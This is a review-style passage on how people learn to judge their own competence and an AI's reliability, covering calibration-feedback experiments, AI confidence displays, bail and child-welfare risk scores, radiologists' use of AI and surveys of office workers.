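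They conclude that overconfidence is one reason people neglect good decision aids. That is plausible, but the third experiment has another possible explanation. Nobody was told the outcomes during its training stage, so only the trained group learned what percentage of their answers were correct. A participant who had just typed in a figure well below 77% had an obvious reason to consult the equation, whether or not she had become less sure of individual answers. This would also explain why the charts had no effect in the second experiment, where everyone had already seen how often they were wrong. Separating the two explanations would require telling some participants only their percentage correct.

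Even the trained group did not learn to tell which of its answers were good. When it disagreed with the equation, it still overestimated its accuracy by 34 points, about as much as the untrained group. It got 68% of its answers right, fewer than if it had always followed the equation.

Ma and colleagues compared calibration feedback with two other ways of getting people to state their confidence more carefully. They asked 241 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with no AI involved. Before giving their confidence in each answer, some participants had to name the facts that counted against it and the most likely reason it might be wrong. Others could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, with 200 coins worth a dollar, but did not see their balance change. The feedback group first did 20 extra cases. After each one, they saw the true answer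 and whether their confidence had been too high, too low or about right. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy at five levels.

On the 20 cases that followed, people who had considered the opposite or received feedback had a lower expected calibration error than a control group. Betting did not reliably lower it. People who considered the opposite found the task more complex and mentally demanding. The control group was the worst calibrated, but its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the feedback and consider-the-opposite groups rated theirs, so people apparently can't tell that they need this kind of training.

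Twenty cases are far too few to measure one person's calibration well, especially when divided among five levels. The feedback may have worked anyway because a large error shows up even in a small sample. It may also have worked partly by improving accuracy. All three trained groups made more accurate predictions than the control group, and the feedback group had seen the answers to 20 more cases. As with the fictitious patients, a person's accuracy can rise to match her confidence without her learning anything about herself.

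Ma and colleagues then gave calibration feedback to 57 people before they worked with an AI, and compared them with 60 who received none. The trained people were again better calibrated in their first answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer, theirs or the AI's, had the higher confidence. They rejected the AI's correct advice less often and made more accurate decisions, but they accepted its wrong advice as often as the untrained people did.

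They may not have been able to do much better on the wrong advice. In the cases Ma and colleagues had prepared for an earlier experiment on the same task, the AI showed high confidence in ten, averaging 90%, and was wrong in one of them. A well-calibrated person who is less confident than the AI should still follow its advice, and will sometimes be wrong. Better calibration would reduce overreliance mainly in people who underrate themselves.

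### Comparing oneself with the AI

Good self-assessment isn't enough if a person misjudges the AI. The hypothetical person described earlier is right 65% of the time and works with an AI that is right 80% of the time. If she thinks she is right only 50% of the time and the AI 60%, she underrates both, but she still follows the AI and gets 80% of her decisions right. If training then teaches her that her own accuracy is 65%, but she still thinks the AI's is 60%, she will start to ignore the AI and get only 65% right, even though her self-assessment is now accurate.

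Something like this may have happened in an experiment reported in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). The experiment gave 249 people logic questions with four possible answers. Participants answered each question alone, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answer. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. They then answered four more questions, followed by another six, and made another estimate. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six.

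For some participants, the four middle questions were a tutorial. These participants saw the correct answer after each question, and if they had answered wrongly, they also read why the correct answer was right and why theirs was wrong. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand because they thought that people who trust their own reasoning might not accept a correction without an explanation. The other participants answered the same four questions without feedback.

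The tutorial improved people's estimates of their own scores. Those who had overrated themselves also became better at deciding when to rely on the AI. But those who had underrated themselves became worse at this and made less accurate decisions, even though they judged themselves better. Across all participants, the improvements in reliance and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the modest participants feel superior to the AI, or that they reacted against the AI after seeing its mistakes. The choice of questions may have encouraged this, because the AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions but only a third of the others, so anyone who judged it by the tutorial would have underrated it. Luck probably explains some of the pattern too, since people who score higher than they expected on six questions have often been lucky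 and will tend to do worse on the next six with or without a tutorial.

A later experiment, *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), had people look for errors in an AI that detected fake hotel reviews, and told them after each review whether the AI's advice had been correct. The advice was wrong in half of these practice cases. This practice also led people to rely on the AI less, but no more appropriately.

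Showing people their own accuracy next to the AI's should avoid the problem, because it corrects their estimates of both. Liang and colleagues studied this with a task in which participants judged whether dots on a screen were drifting left or right. Participants got about 95% of the easy displays right and little more than half of the hard ones. The algorithm was right 70% of the time on both kinds, and the researchers told participants so. With equal numbers of each, a person working alone would get about 74% right, one who always followed the algorithm would get 70%, and one who used it only for the hard displays would get about 82%.

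In one experiment, 162 students could request an algorithm's answer if they waited one second for it. After every 80 displays, half of them saw a summary of their accuracy on easy and hard displays and the number of times they had used the algorithm. Students made most of their requests on hard displays, but they made too few. The summaries had no overall effect on how often students asked for help, but earlier practice did. Students who had first tried 80 hard displays with feedback later requested help on 40% of the hard ones, compared with 30% for students who had practiced only on easy ones. The practice had not made them any better at the task, so presumably they asked more often because they had learned how bad they were at it.

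Among students who had practiced only on easy displays, those who got summaries asked for help on 15% of all displays, compared with 24% for those who did not. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students used the summaries to follow their own progress rather than to compare themselves with the algorithm. Someone who improves from 52% to 56% may feel encouraged to keep trying, although 56% is still much worse than 70%.

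In the next experiment, all 65 participants saw the algorithm's accuracy as well as their own after each block. Half also read that the best strategy was to use the algorithm for every hard display. People who got this hint requested help on 56% of the hard displays and the others on 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Requests for help on hard displays increased over the six blocks, but because everyone saw both accuracy scores, the experiment doesn't show whether seeing them caused the increase. The researchers had also changed the payment scheme, so the 47% isn't directly comparable with the 40% in the earlier experiment.

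The summaries may have been less useful than they look because they gave each person's accuracy on all the hard displays in a block, including those where the person had used the algorithm. Participants averaged about 64% by this measure, six points below the algorithm, but had scored only 52% on the hard displays they practiced on alone. The summaries therefore hid most of the gap between people's own accuracy and the algorithm's. A better summary would separate the cases people decided themselves from those where they had help. At work, this is possible only if people record their own answer before they see the advice.

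### Learning from the AI's confidence

People can learn from outcomes much faster when they are interpreting a clearer signal than their own confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving colored dots and then saw an AI's judgment of which color had more dots, with a confidence score. They had to say whether the AI was correct, and found out immediately. Both colors had the same number of dots, so people could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

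Some participants worked with an overconfident AI, whose answers were probably wrong when its confidence was below about 75%. They judged the AI correctly 55% of the time in the first ten of 50 trials and 87% in the last ten. Others had an underconfident AI and improved from 62% to 88%. Participants did worse with an AI that was more often right when it was less confident. Their average accuracy rose from 42% to only 69%, and 44% of them were still at 60% or below over the last 20 trials. People seem to expect high confidence to mean that an answer is probably right. They could learn how high the confidence had to be, but many couldn't learn that higher confidence meant an answer was less likely to be right.

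This is consistent with the argument that outcomes teach calibration slowly. In the dots task, the AI's confidence was so informative that a perfect learner could have correctly judged whether its answers were right 97% of the time, and participants only had to find a cutoff. The people who judged jurors were on average only three to seven points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so even a perfect learner would have struggled to use their confidence to identify their errors. Outcome feedback can teach someone how to interpret confidence, but it can't make uninformative confidence informative. An AI used at work may also give much less informative confidence scores than the one in the dots task.

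Li, Yang and colleagues found that people's self-confidence moves toward the AI's confidence, so an AI that shows less confidence might make overconfident people better calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports a test of this with 300 novices, who judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast. Blasts are immature cells, and too many of them suggest cancer.

Participants first studied 40 examples and judged 100 cells, learning the true type after each. They then judged another 100, this time seeing an AI's prediction after each instead of the true type. The researchers had told them the AI was about 94% accurate. Finally, they judged new cells without feedback or AI, for a bonus that depended on how accurate their probability estimates were.

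All participants saw predictions from the same AI, in one of three versions. A third saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system because the researchers had trained it to reproduce the average probabilities that people gave. Another third saw probabilities corrected to match the AI's real accuracy, and more than 80% of these were below 10% or above 90%. The rest saw only "blast" or "non-blast". The correction never moved a probability across 50%, so the AI was equally accurate in every version.

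Only the cautious probabilities improved people's later calibration. The paper measures calibration error as the average squared gap between the probabilities a person stated and how often those cells were blasts. In the group that had seen cautious probabilities, this error fell by 0.020, to 0.041, which means the typical gap shrank from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. Expected calibration error also fell, by 4.6 points. In the other two groups, the average squared gap was essentially unchanged.

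Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, from just under 70%, so the cautious group had no comparable advantage in accuracy. This is because its members became less certain in general. Before seeing the AI, people gave a probability of at most 10% or at least 90% for almost half of the cells. In the cautious group, this share later fell below 40%. But someone who used to say 95% for one cell and 85% for another, and now says 80% and 70%, still classifies both as blasts. She would have to learn more about the cells to become more accurate.

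People could also have learned which cells were hard to classify, which would have made their confidence more useful even if their classifications stayed the same. To check for this, the researchers mathematically removed any uniform change in each person's confidence. The adjusted confidence was slightly more informative than before people saw the AI's output, but no more so in the groups that had seen probabilities than in the group that had seen only verdicts. This part of the analysis was exploratory and relied on comparing curves by eye, but it fits the other results, in that people copied the AI's general level of confidence but not how it varied from cell to cell.

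Making people less certain in general may stop an overconfident person from overruling good advice, but it won't help her find the cases where she is right and the AI is wrong. It would presumably harm people who are already too unsure of themselves. While people are still using the AI, its cautious display may also lead them to ignore good advice. By contrast, the paper notes, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people sometimes make more accurate decisions when an AI shows more extreme confidence than it should. A hospital might therefore want one display for training and another for daily work, and would have to tell its doctors which one they were looking at.

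The experiment took about an hour, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. It does provide some further evidence on outcome feedback. All participants had learned the true type of 100 cells before they used the AI, and two of the three groups were as badly calibrated in the final test as they had been on those 100 cells.

### What each form costs and which answers it needs

| Form of feedback | What it improved | Cost or side effect | Known answers required |
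|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome after each case (Sieck and Arkes) | Overall estimates in part, but not confidence in single answers | Lowered estimates that were already about right | One for each of 120 cases |
| Charts of confidence and accuracy (Sieck and Arkes) | Nothing detectable | Little extra time | 120 cases |
| The same kind of chart, with questions from memory (Sieck and Arkes) | Use of the equation and accuracy | People must work through their own results | 60 cases |
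| Feedback on confidence after each case, then a chart (Ma and colleagues) | Calibration, underreliance and accuracy | A separate session | 20 cases |
| Considering the opposite (Ma and colleagues) | Calibration and accuracy without an AI | More mental effort in every case | None |
| Tutorial with explanations (He and colleagues) | Estimates of one's own score | Worse reliance among people who had underrated themselves | Four cases, with written explanations |
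| Summary of one's own accuracy (Liang and colleagues) | No overall effect on use of the algorithm | May encourage people to keep trying alone | Every case in each block of 80 |
| Cautious AI probabilities (*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*) | Calibration without the AI | Understates how reliable the AI is | None while people watch the AI, but 100 cases beforehand |

Considering the opposite doesn't require knowing outcomes, so people could use it in jobs where they never learn how their decisions turned out. Ma and colleagues advise against it for quick decisions. An experienced clinician with a full waiting room would probably stop answering its questions properly while she still had many patients to see.

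Most of the other methods need cases with known answers, but these don't have to come from the person's own recent work. A hospital that never finds out what happened to its patients could ask specialists to decide the answers to a few hundred old cases and train its doctors on those. The blood-cell researchers did much the same, using classifications on which three specialists had all agreed.

Choosing the training cases is difficult. Specialists agree most readily on clear cases, but a doctor who practices only on those will overestimate her accuracy. If the hospital instead picks cases that its doctors often get wrong, they may become less confident in their ordinary work than they should be. Either way, the training would mislead each doctor about how well she judges her patients, even though it accurately measured how well she judges the training cases.

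## Surveys and observation at work: late, partial and missing outcomes

In an experiment, researchers decide which answers to reveal and when. At work, the decision itself often determines whether there is an outcome to learn from, and that outcome may be reported to someone other than the person who decided. The table shows how this happens for three kinds of decision that people make with software's help.

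| Decision | Which cases get an outcome | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a defendant before trial | Only defendants the judge releases | Any time before the trial | The police or a court, but not always the same judge |
| Whether to investigate a call about a child | Calls that staff investigate; otherwise only families about whom someone calls again | After a social worker's visit, or at the next call | The social worker, or whoever takes the next call |
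| Whether to call a patient back after a mammogram | Patients who come back for more images; otherwise only those who return for screening or fall ill | A week in one observed case; otherwise possibly years | Whoever reads the next images |

### Bail and selective labels

A judge in an American bail hearing decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could improve these decisions. They could see which released defendants committed crimes, but nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the known outcome of a case.

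This is the same problem as in Einhorn and Hogarth's hiring example, but here it also limits the feedback that anyone else could give the judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 50, of whom 5 commit a crime before trial. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 12 do. The strict judge's rate is lower, at 10% against 15%, but perhaps only because she released fewer people. A court that sent the judges these percentages as summary feedback could easily mislead them.

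Researchers can partly get around this if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. The lenient judge will then have released some people much like those the strict judge jailed. An algorithm can rank the lenient judge's 80 released defendants by risk, and researchers can look up how many of the 50 it ranked safest committed a crime. If only 3 did, the algorithm would have done better than the strict judge while releasing just as many people. But this comparison needs many cases, and the strict judge can't learn from it which of the 50 people she jailed she could have released.

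Like the loan officer, a judge who does hear about her mistakes learns only of those she made by trusting someone, so she will probably become more cautious. Learning about outcomes can therefore discourage her from overruling an algorithm to release people, but not from overruling it to jail them.

Even a known outcome doesn't fully show whether a judge decided well. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge who worries mainly about violence might reasonably release a likely shoplifter whom the algorithm rates as high risk, and a later theft would not prove that she had misjudged him.

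### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that displays a risk score from 1 to 20. The program uses public records to estimate how likely the authorities are to place the child outside the home, or how likely someone is to call about the child again. If the placement score is 18 or higher, the program flags the call, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

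For a time, some of the scores were wrong because the program's database queries returned zeros instead of real entries. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this error to test whether staff followed bad advice. They recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and examined 11,802 calls from the 19 months before the program started and the 17 months after.

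Staff did use the program. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but they chose different kinds of calls. Among calls with a recalculated score high enough for a flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also overruled it fairly often. Staff declined to investigate 34% of the calls flagged on their screens and 43% of those flagged by mistake, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. The other 57% of mistaken flags led to an investigation.

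Scores that were too low misled staff less. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate a call that should have carried a flag whatever score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

So experienced staff can resist a faulty score without waiting to learn how the case turned out. This doesn't show that they knew how good their own judgment was, because they often had better information than the program. They heard the call and could open the same county records that the program had failed to read properly. They had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after such a program is introduced would do as well.

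The comparison is open to some doubt because the recalculated score is what the program should have displayed, which is not the same as the child's real risk. A few of the differences between the two scores also arose because the county's information about a family had changed since the call. An investigation could itself cause such changes, making it look as if staff had spotted a score that was too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

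Outcomes are available for some of the decisions. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family should receive services. The share of investigated calls that led to services rose from 18% before the program to 21% after it. The share that the county linked to an open case rose from 19% to 23%, and the share that led to neither fell from 63% to 56%. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff were right to distrust many of the low scores.

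But the figures cover only calls that staff chose to investigate, and the outcome is another professional's judgment. The figures also don't show whether the person who took the call heard what the social worker found, so we can't tell whether learning the outcomes helped staff catch the errors.

The study is more informative about drift. The share of high-risk calls that staff investigated jumped in the month the program started, and the increase lasted through the end of 2017. So staff as a group did not gradually start ignoring the program. Some may have done so while others followed it more, and an average would hide this. The need for a supervisor's approval probably also kept the rate up.

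Staff corrected for the errors call by call, but apparently without realizing that the program was broken. The program showed them a score but not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying those facts might have exposed the fault, but might also have led staff to stop looking at the original records. A person can therefore make good decisions about individual cases and still misjudge how reliable the system is.

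People may also catch errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on sentencing recommendations in Maryland that were wrong because of human mistakes. For violent offenses, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discounted those that were mistakenly severe.

### Radiologists and marks they could not verify

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent ten months from January 2019 observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, covering over 1,000 diagnoses in three departments. In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's, so they could see whether the two agreed. The opinions mostly differed, and the AI gave no reasons for its own.

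The breast radiologists each read images from over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on most. The AI usually marked areas they had judged normal. They glanced at these areas again and dismissed the marks as false positives. After years of this, most of them thought the AI added nothing, and one said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

They may have been right, but Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell, because nobody had full information on how the patients fared later. The little information that did come back could easily fail to reach the person who needed it. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about a spot that the AI had not marked. A week later, a colleague read the new images, judged the spot benign and noticed that the AI had left it unmarked. The first radiologist could have learned from this that the AI might have spared the patient a second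 visit. But the new reading was only a second opinion, and it would take years to confirm that the patient was healthy.

The software's developers had trained the breast and lung systems on large collections of scans with long-term results, the kind of follow-up that the radiologists lacked.

The chest radiologists looked for small lung nodules that might be cancer. Their AI also marked many areas they had passed over, but they examined each mark closely and often changed their diagnosis. One said the AI sometimes found something real that she had missed, which made her want to keep checking its marks. A CT scan shows the lungs in thin slices. Radiologists can change the contrast, follow a blood vessel from slice to slice, or compare the scan with an older one, and they can often decide within a minute or so whether a mark is a nodule or a piece of bone.

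This gave the chest radiologists almost immediate feedback on the AI, but they supplied it themselves, so a radiologist who doesn't recognize a nodule when the AI points to it will count a correct mark as an error. Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure whether the extra work made the diagnoses more accurate.

In the third department, radiologists judged the maturity of children's bones from an x-ray of the hand. They compared the x-ray with a textbook that has one picture for each year of age, while the AI gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months. In published tests, the AI's labels of "normal" or "abnormal" had matched those of specialists over 95% of the time. Yet the radiologists found that its estimate of bone age roughly matched theirs in only about a third of cases.

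Both figures can be true, because two estimates can differ by several months and still fall within the normal range. But the radiologists saw the disagreement about age, and it unsettled them, although they rarely changed their answers. Some suspected the AI was inaccurate, while one wondered, "Maybe it's just me and I don't know how to read bone ages". Without outcomes to check against, they judged both the AI and themselves by whether they agreed, even though much of the disagreement may not have affected the diagnosis.

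Missing outcomes alone don't seem to explain why the breast radiologists ignored their AI. The chest radiologists didn't ignore theirs, and Lebovitz and colleagues don't describe them as hearing any more about how patients fared. They suggest three other reasons: how much time the radiologists had, how much the AI reduced their doubts, and how much else they could examine to check it. These explanations are plausible but hard to separate, since the departments differed in all three ways. The tools also date from 2019 or earlier, and radiologists might be more receptive to a newer one that marks fewer healthy areas.

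The complaint has outlasted those tools. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an editorial in which Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar argued that AI and radiologists should have clearly separate roles. Rajpurkar called the field "stuck between distrust and dependence". Separate roles could save radiologists from reconciling two opinions on every scan. But if the AI read some scans alone, there would be no human reading to compare with its own, and its mistakes would be found mainly by following up patients.

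### Alarms: visible errors and invisible ones

False alarms are much easier to notice than missed cases. Suppose 10 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition. An alert goes off for 8 of them and for 92 healthy patients. A clinician who responds to all 100 alerts soon sees that 92 were false. But the 2 sick patients without an alert look like the 898 healthy patients without one. If another hospital diagnoses them a month later, probably nobody will connect the diagnosis with the missing alert.

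She therefore learns that the system raises too many alarms, but not that it misses a fifth of the sick patients. She may come to dismiss its warnings but still assume that a patient is well when it gives none, which would be both bias against automation and complacency toward the same system.

Her dismissals will also seem more accurate than they are. Suppose she dismisses 60 alerts after a quick look, and 5 of those patients were sick. She was right 55 times out of 60, or 92%. If she later hears about only one of the five, she will think she was right 59 times, or 98%.

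The example also shows why a high override rate is not evidence of bias. A clinician who could perfectly tell true alerts from false ones would override 92% of them. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial overrode the AI much less often, but much less well. They rejected less than a quarter of its outputs outright, and the panel of physicians thought fewer than a third of their responses were justified. The panel's verdict is uncertain because it was not based on what later happened to the patients, and a clinician may have known something about a patient that the panel did not.

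The hotline staff still investigated around 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, many of which should have been scored higher. One likely reason they did not rely on the score alone is that they had to decide about every call anyway. A clinician who gets no alert has no such decision to make, and may never look for the problem that the system missed.

Visible failures might also explain why researchers have found too much reliance in some jobs and too little in others. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that studies of overreliance mostly concern cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control, where people could in principle find the right answer. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern forecasts, such as sales or rearrests. Even the best possible forecast is often wrong, so anyone who follows the results will see it fail. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that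 people rely less on an algorithm after watching it repeat the same mistake, as might happen with an alarm that keeps going off for the same harmless reason.

Neither the hotline study nor the radiology study varied how much feedback people received, so neither isolates its effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues knew the outcomes of some calls, but not what staff would have decided about each one before seeing the score. Lebovitz and colleagues saw radiologists form a first opinion, but had no reliable outcomes to compare it with. An employer could test the effect better by recording each person's judgment before the advice appears, then sending follow-up results to a random subset of staff. It would also need outcomes for a sample of the cases on which nobody acted. A hospital could get these by inviting some patients with dismissed alerts back for an examination, but a court could hardly release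 defendants at random to learn the outcomes.

### What knowledge workers report

People who use generative AI in office work get uneven feedback. A programmer can run the code a model has written and see at once whether it works, but someone who sends an email may never learn whether a better one would have got a different answer. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used these tools at work at least weekly. One participant wrote marketing text that another part of the team checked and rewrote, so he had little reason to check it himself. Another heard from colleagues that a document ChatGPT had helped her write was poor, but she didn't know how she could have improved it.

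Participants described 936 tasks for which they had used AI. For each, they rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate what it produced. They reported thinking critically about 59% of the tasks. The researchers had explained critical thinking to them with examples such as checking the accuracy of code or the tone of an email.

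People reported critical thinking less often when they were more confident in the AI, and more often when they were more confident in themselves or in their ability to evaluate its output. The researchers used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of reporting critical thinking vary with each factor. The coefficient for confidence in the AI was −0.69, so each extra point on the confidence scale was associated with about half the odds. The table shows what the coefficients would mean for a worker who starts with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking.

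| One point more confidence in | Coefficient | Chance of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | 43% |
| One's own ability to do it without AI | 0.26 | 66% |
| One's ability to evaluate the AI's output | 0.31 | 67% |

General trust in generative AI made no detectable difference once the model included these ratings. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, conclude from the survey that whether confidence helps or harms critical thinking depends on what people are confident about. But the survey doesn't establish that confidence affects critical thinking, because the checking could have come first. Someone who checks an answer and finds a mistake may then lose confidence in the AI.

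The participants' explanations support the idea that confidence in the AI reduces checking. In 83 of the 319 responses, people gave trusting or relying on the AI as a reason for not thinking critically. But 44 responses mentioned a lack of time, including one from a salesman with a daily quota, and 58 described difficulty in checking the output, often because the person didn't know the subject well enough. Better feedback on their own competence might have shown some participants which answers they were unable to judge, but it would not have given them more time.

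*Beyond the Steeper Curve* reads the survey as evidence that self-confidence changes how strongly trust in AI reduces critical thinking. Lee and colleagues' regression did not test this, because it estimated a separate association for each kind of confidence and not whether the association for one depends on the level of another. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also argues that confidence does harm when it comes from fluent AI output rather than from feedback on real competence. That may be so, but Lee and colleagues did not ask participants where their confidence came from or whether they had learned how their work turned out.

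The survey also didn't measure how skilled the workers were. A worker who is certain she could do a task without AI may be wrong, and one who reports thinking critically may still overlook errors. Overconfident and skilled people would give the same answers to these questions. The survey therefore can't show whether people who judged themselves accurately used AI any better than those who didn't.

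Confidence may also mean something different after someone has used the AI. In the event-planning experiments in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, advice from AI made people more confident in both the AI and themselves, but those who relied on the advice didn't check it thoroughly and missed important information. The survey, by contrast, linked self-confidence with more checking. The two results needn't conflict, because the survey asked about people's ability to do a task without AI, while the experiments asked how confident they had been in planning the event, with or without its help. But an employer who asks staff how confident they feel after a year of working with AI could easily mistake the AI's contribution for the staff's own skill.

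## Models and studies over time: does the benefit of decision support last?

In the hundred hypothetical decisions, a person who is right 65% of the time disagrees 41 times with an AI that is right 80% of the time. The AI is right in 28 of these disagreements and the person in 13. If she follows it in a share f of them, picked at random, her average number of correct decisions is

52 + 28f + 13(1 − f) = 65 + 15f

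where the 52 are the cases that both get right. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, the same calculation gives 65 − 5f.

| Disagreements in which she follows the AI | Correct if the AI is right 80% of the time | Correct if the AI is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 65 |
| One in five | 68 | 64 |
| Half | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| All | 80 | 60 |

Suppose she follows the AI every time at first but grows steadily more skeptical, until after a year she follows it in only one of every five disagreements. Over that year she averages 74 correct decisions in a hundred, so she gets 9 of the 15 extra correct decisions that the AI could give her. If she keeps following it at that final rate, she gets only 3 of the 15, although the AI is no less accurate.

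Complacency does less harm than this while the AI stays the same. Someone who always follows the AI gets 80 right, and she can do better only by telling good advice from bad. If she accepts the AI's answer in 25 of the 28 disagreements where it is right, and keeps her own in 8 of the 13 where she is right, she gets 85. If she then stops checking and always follows the AI, she drops back to 80, which is still far better than working alone.

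If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, a user who always follows it does worse than she would alone. If she sees no outcomes, her only clue is that the AI agrees with her in 53% of cases instead of 59%. She can notice this only if she still forms her own judgment first. Even then, she would need about 420 cases for an 80% chance of noticing the change, assuming she knows the earlier agreement rate exactly and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If she learned whether the AI was right, about 30 cases would be enough.

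The calculation assumes yes/no questions and a person whose own accuracy stays at 65%. The formula holds even if the person and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong, because it depends only on the 15-point difference in accuracy. But the agreement rates and the figure of 85 assume that the two make errors independently.

### How much accurate self-assessment is worth

A person who overrates herself in this example could lose all 15 points, but real people seldom ignore an AI completely. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how much calibration matters in practice. They asked 732 Americans to judge the chance that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21, and did not tell them the true ages. A random two-thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. They knew that the AI was more accurate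 than the average person but less accurate than the best.

Working alone, participants were right about 65% of the time, and their average confidence was almost 11 points too high. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained a further 1.4 points. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. The shortfall for overconfident people came mainly from photographs the AI got right, and for underconfident people from those it got wrong.

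Calibration made no detectable difference for people who never saw the AI, so it was probably not just a sign of general ability. But Caplin and colleagues randomized who saw the AI, not how well calibrated people were, and people who know their limits may also weigh advice more carefully.

The same caution applies to their simulation of perfect calibration. The AI narrowed the accuracy gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9. In the simulation, perfect calibration narrowed it further, to 2.3, because the least accurate people also tended to be the worst calibrated.

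Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI raised their accuracy by half a percentage point, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a point more from AI than equally accurate colleagues. This association is no longer statistically significant when Martin measures calibration by expected calibration error instead of the gap between average confidence and accuracy. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five experts, who could share the same mistakes.

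Both results suggest that knowing one's own competence helps, but by much less than the 15 points in the example. Most people follow an AI some of the time however competent they think they are, so judging their own competence more accurately changes only some of their decisions.

### Present accuracy against later learning

What people learn about a task also depends on what the system shows them. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models an assistant that selects information for a person instead of recommending an answer. In the main example, a doctor estimates a patient's risk of infection. An algorithm selects the tests she runs, but she interprets the results and may give a test too much or too little weight.

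Let aᵢ be the true weight of test i and hᵢ the weight the doctor gives it. If the tests are independent, on a common scale, and she is right about the average risk, her mean squared error is

error = Σ aᵢ² (tests she doesn't run) + Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² (tests she runs)

A test therefore helps only if her error in weighting it is smaller than its correct weight. If the correct weight is positive, she must give the test more than zero but less than twice that weight.

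Noti and colleagues illustrate this with three tests whose true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor starts with weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Test 1 is the most informative, but she overweights it so badly that she does better without it. The table compares her error on the first patient with her error after she has learned the true weight of each test she runs.

| Tests the algorithm chooses | Error on the first patient | Error after learning |
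|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.0925 | 0.09 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 |

If using a test once is enough to learn its weight, running all three tests gives a lower total error from the third patient on. An algorithm that minimizes error on the current patient would never choose test 1, so the doctor would never find out that she misunderstands it. Noti and colleagues prove that the best plan can always use the same set of tests for every patient. That set is more informative the more the designer values future patients and the faster the doctor learns.

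The model doesn't specify what feedback the doctor receives. It assumes that her weights approach the true ones as she uses the tests, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose that each patient whose outcome she learns removes a tenth of her squared error about test 1. Including test 1 then becomes worthwhile after about 26 patients if she learns every outcome, and after about 260 if she learns one in ten. If she never learns any, it never becomes worthwhile, and the algorithm's best option is to withhold the most useful test from her permanently.

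### When people lose the aid

Skill and self-assessment can get worse separately, and they do harm at different times. Suppose the person in the running example gets out of practice and her accuracy without the AI falls from 65% to 60%. As long as she always follows the AI, she still gets 80 decisions right, and she loses the five points only when the system is down. If her accuracy instead stays at 65% but she comes to believe it is 85%, she may start to overrule the AI and lose up to 15 points while the system is running. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* likewise notes that two people can produce identical work with AI but differ in how well they could spot its errors or manage without it.

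Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, tested skill by taking an AI away without warning. They had 291 people in Britain each make 60 investment decisions between a risky asset and a safe one. Participants saw the opinions of four invented experts, whose reliability depended on the state of the economy. One expert was right 80% of the time when the economy was good and half the time when it was bad. Participants could learn this pattern because they found out the right answer after every decision. For the first 30 decisions, about half of the participants also saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 85% of the time.

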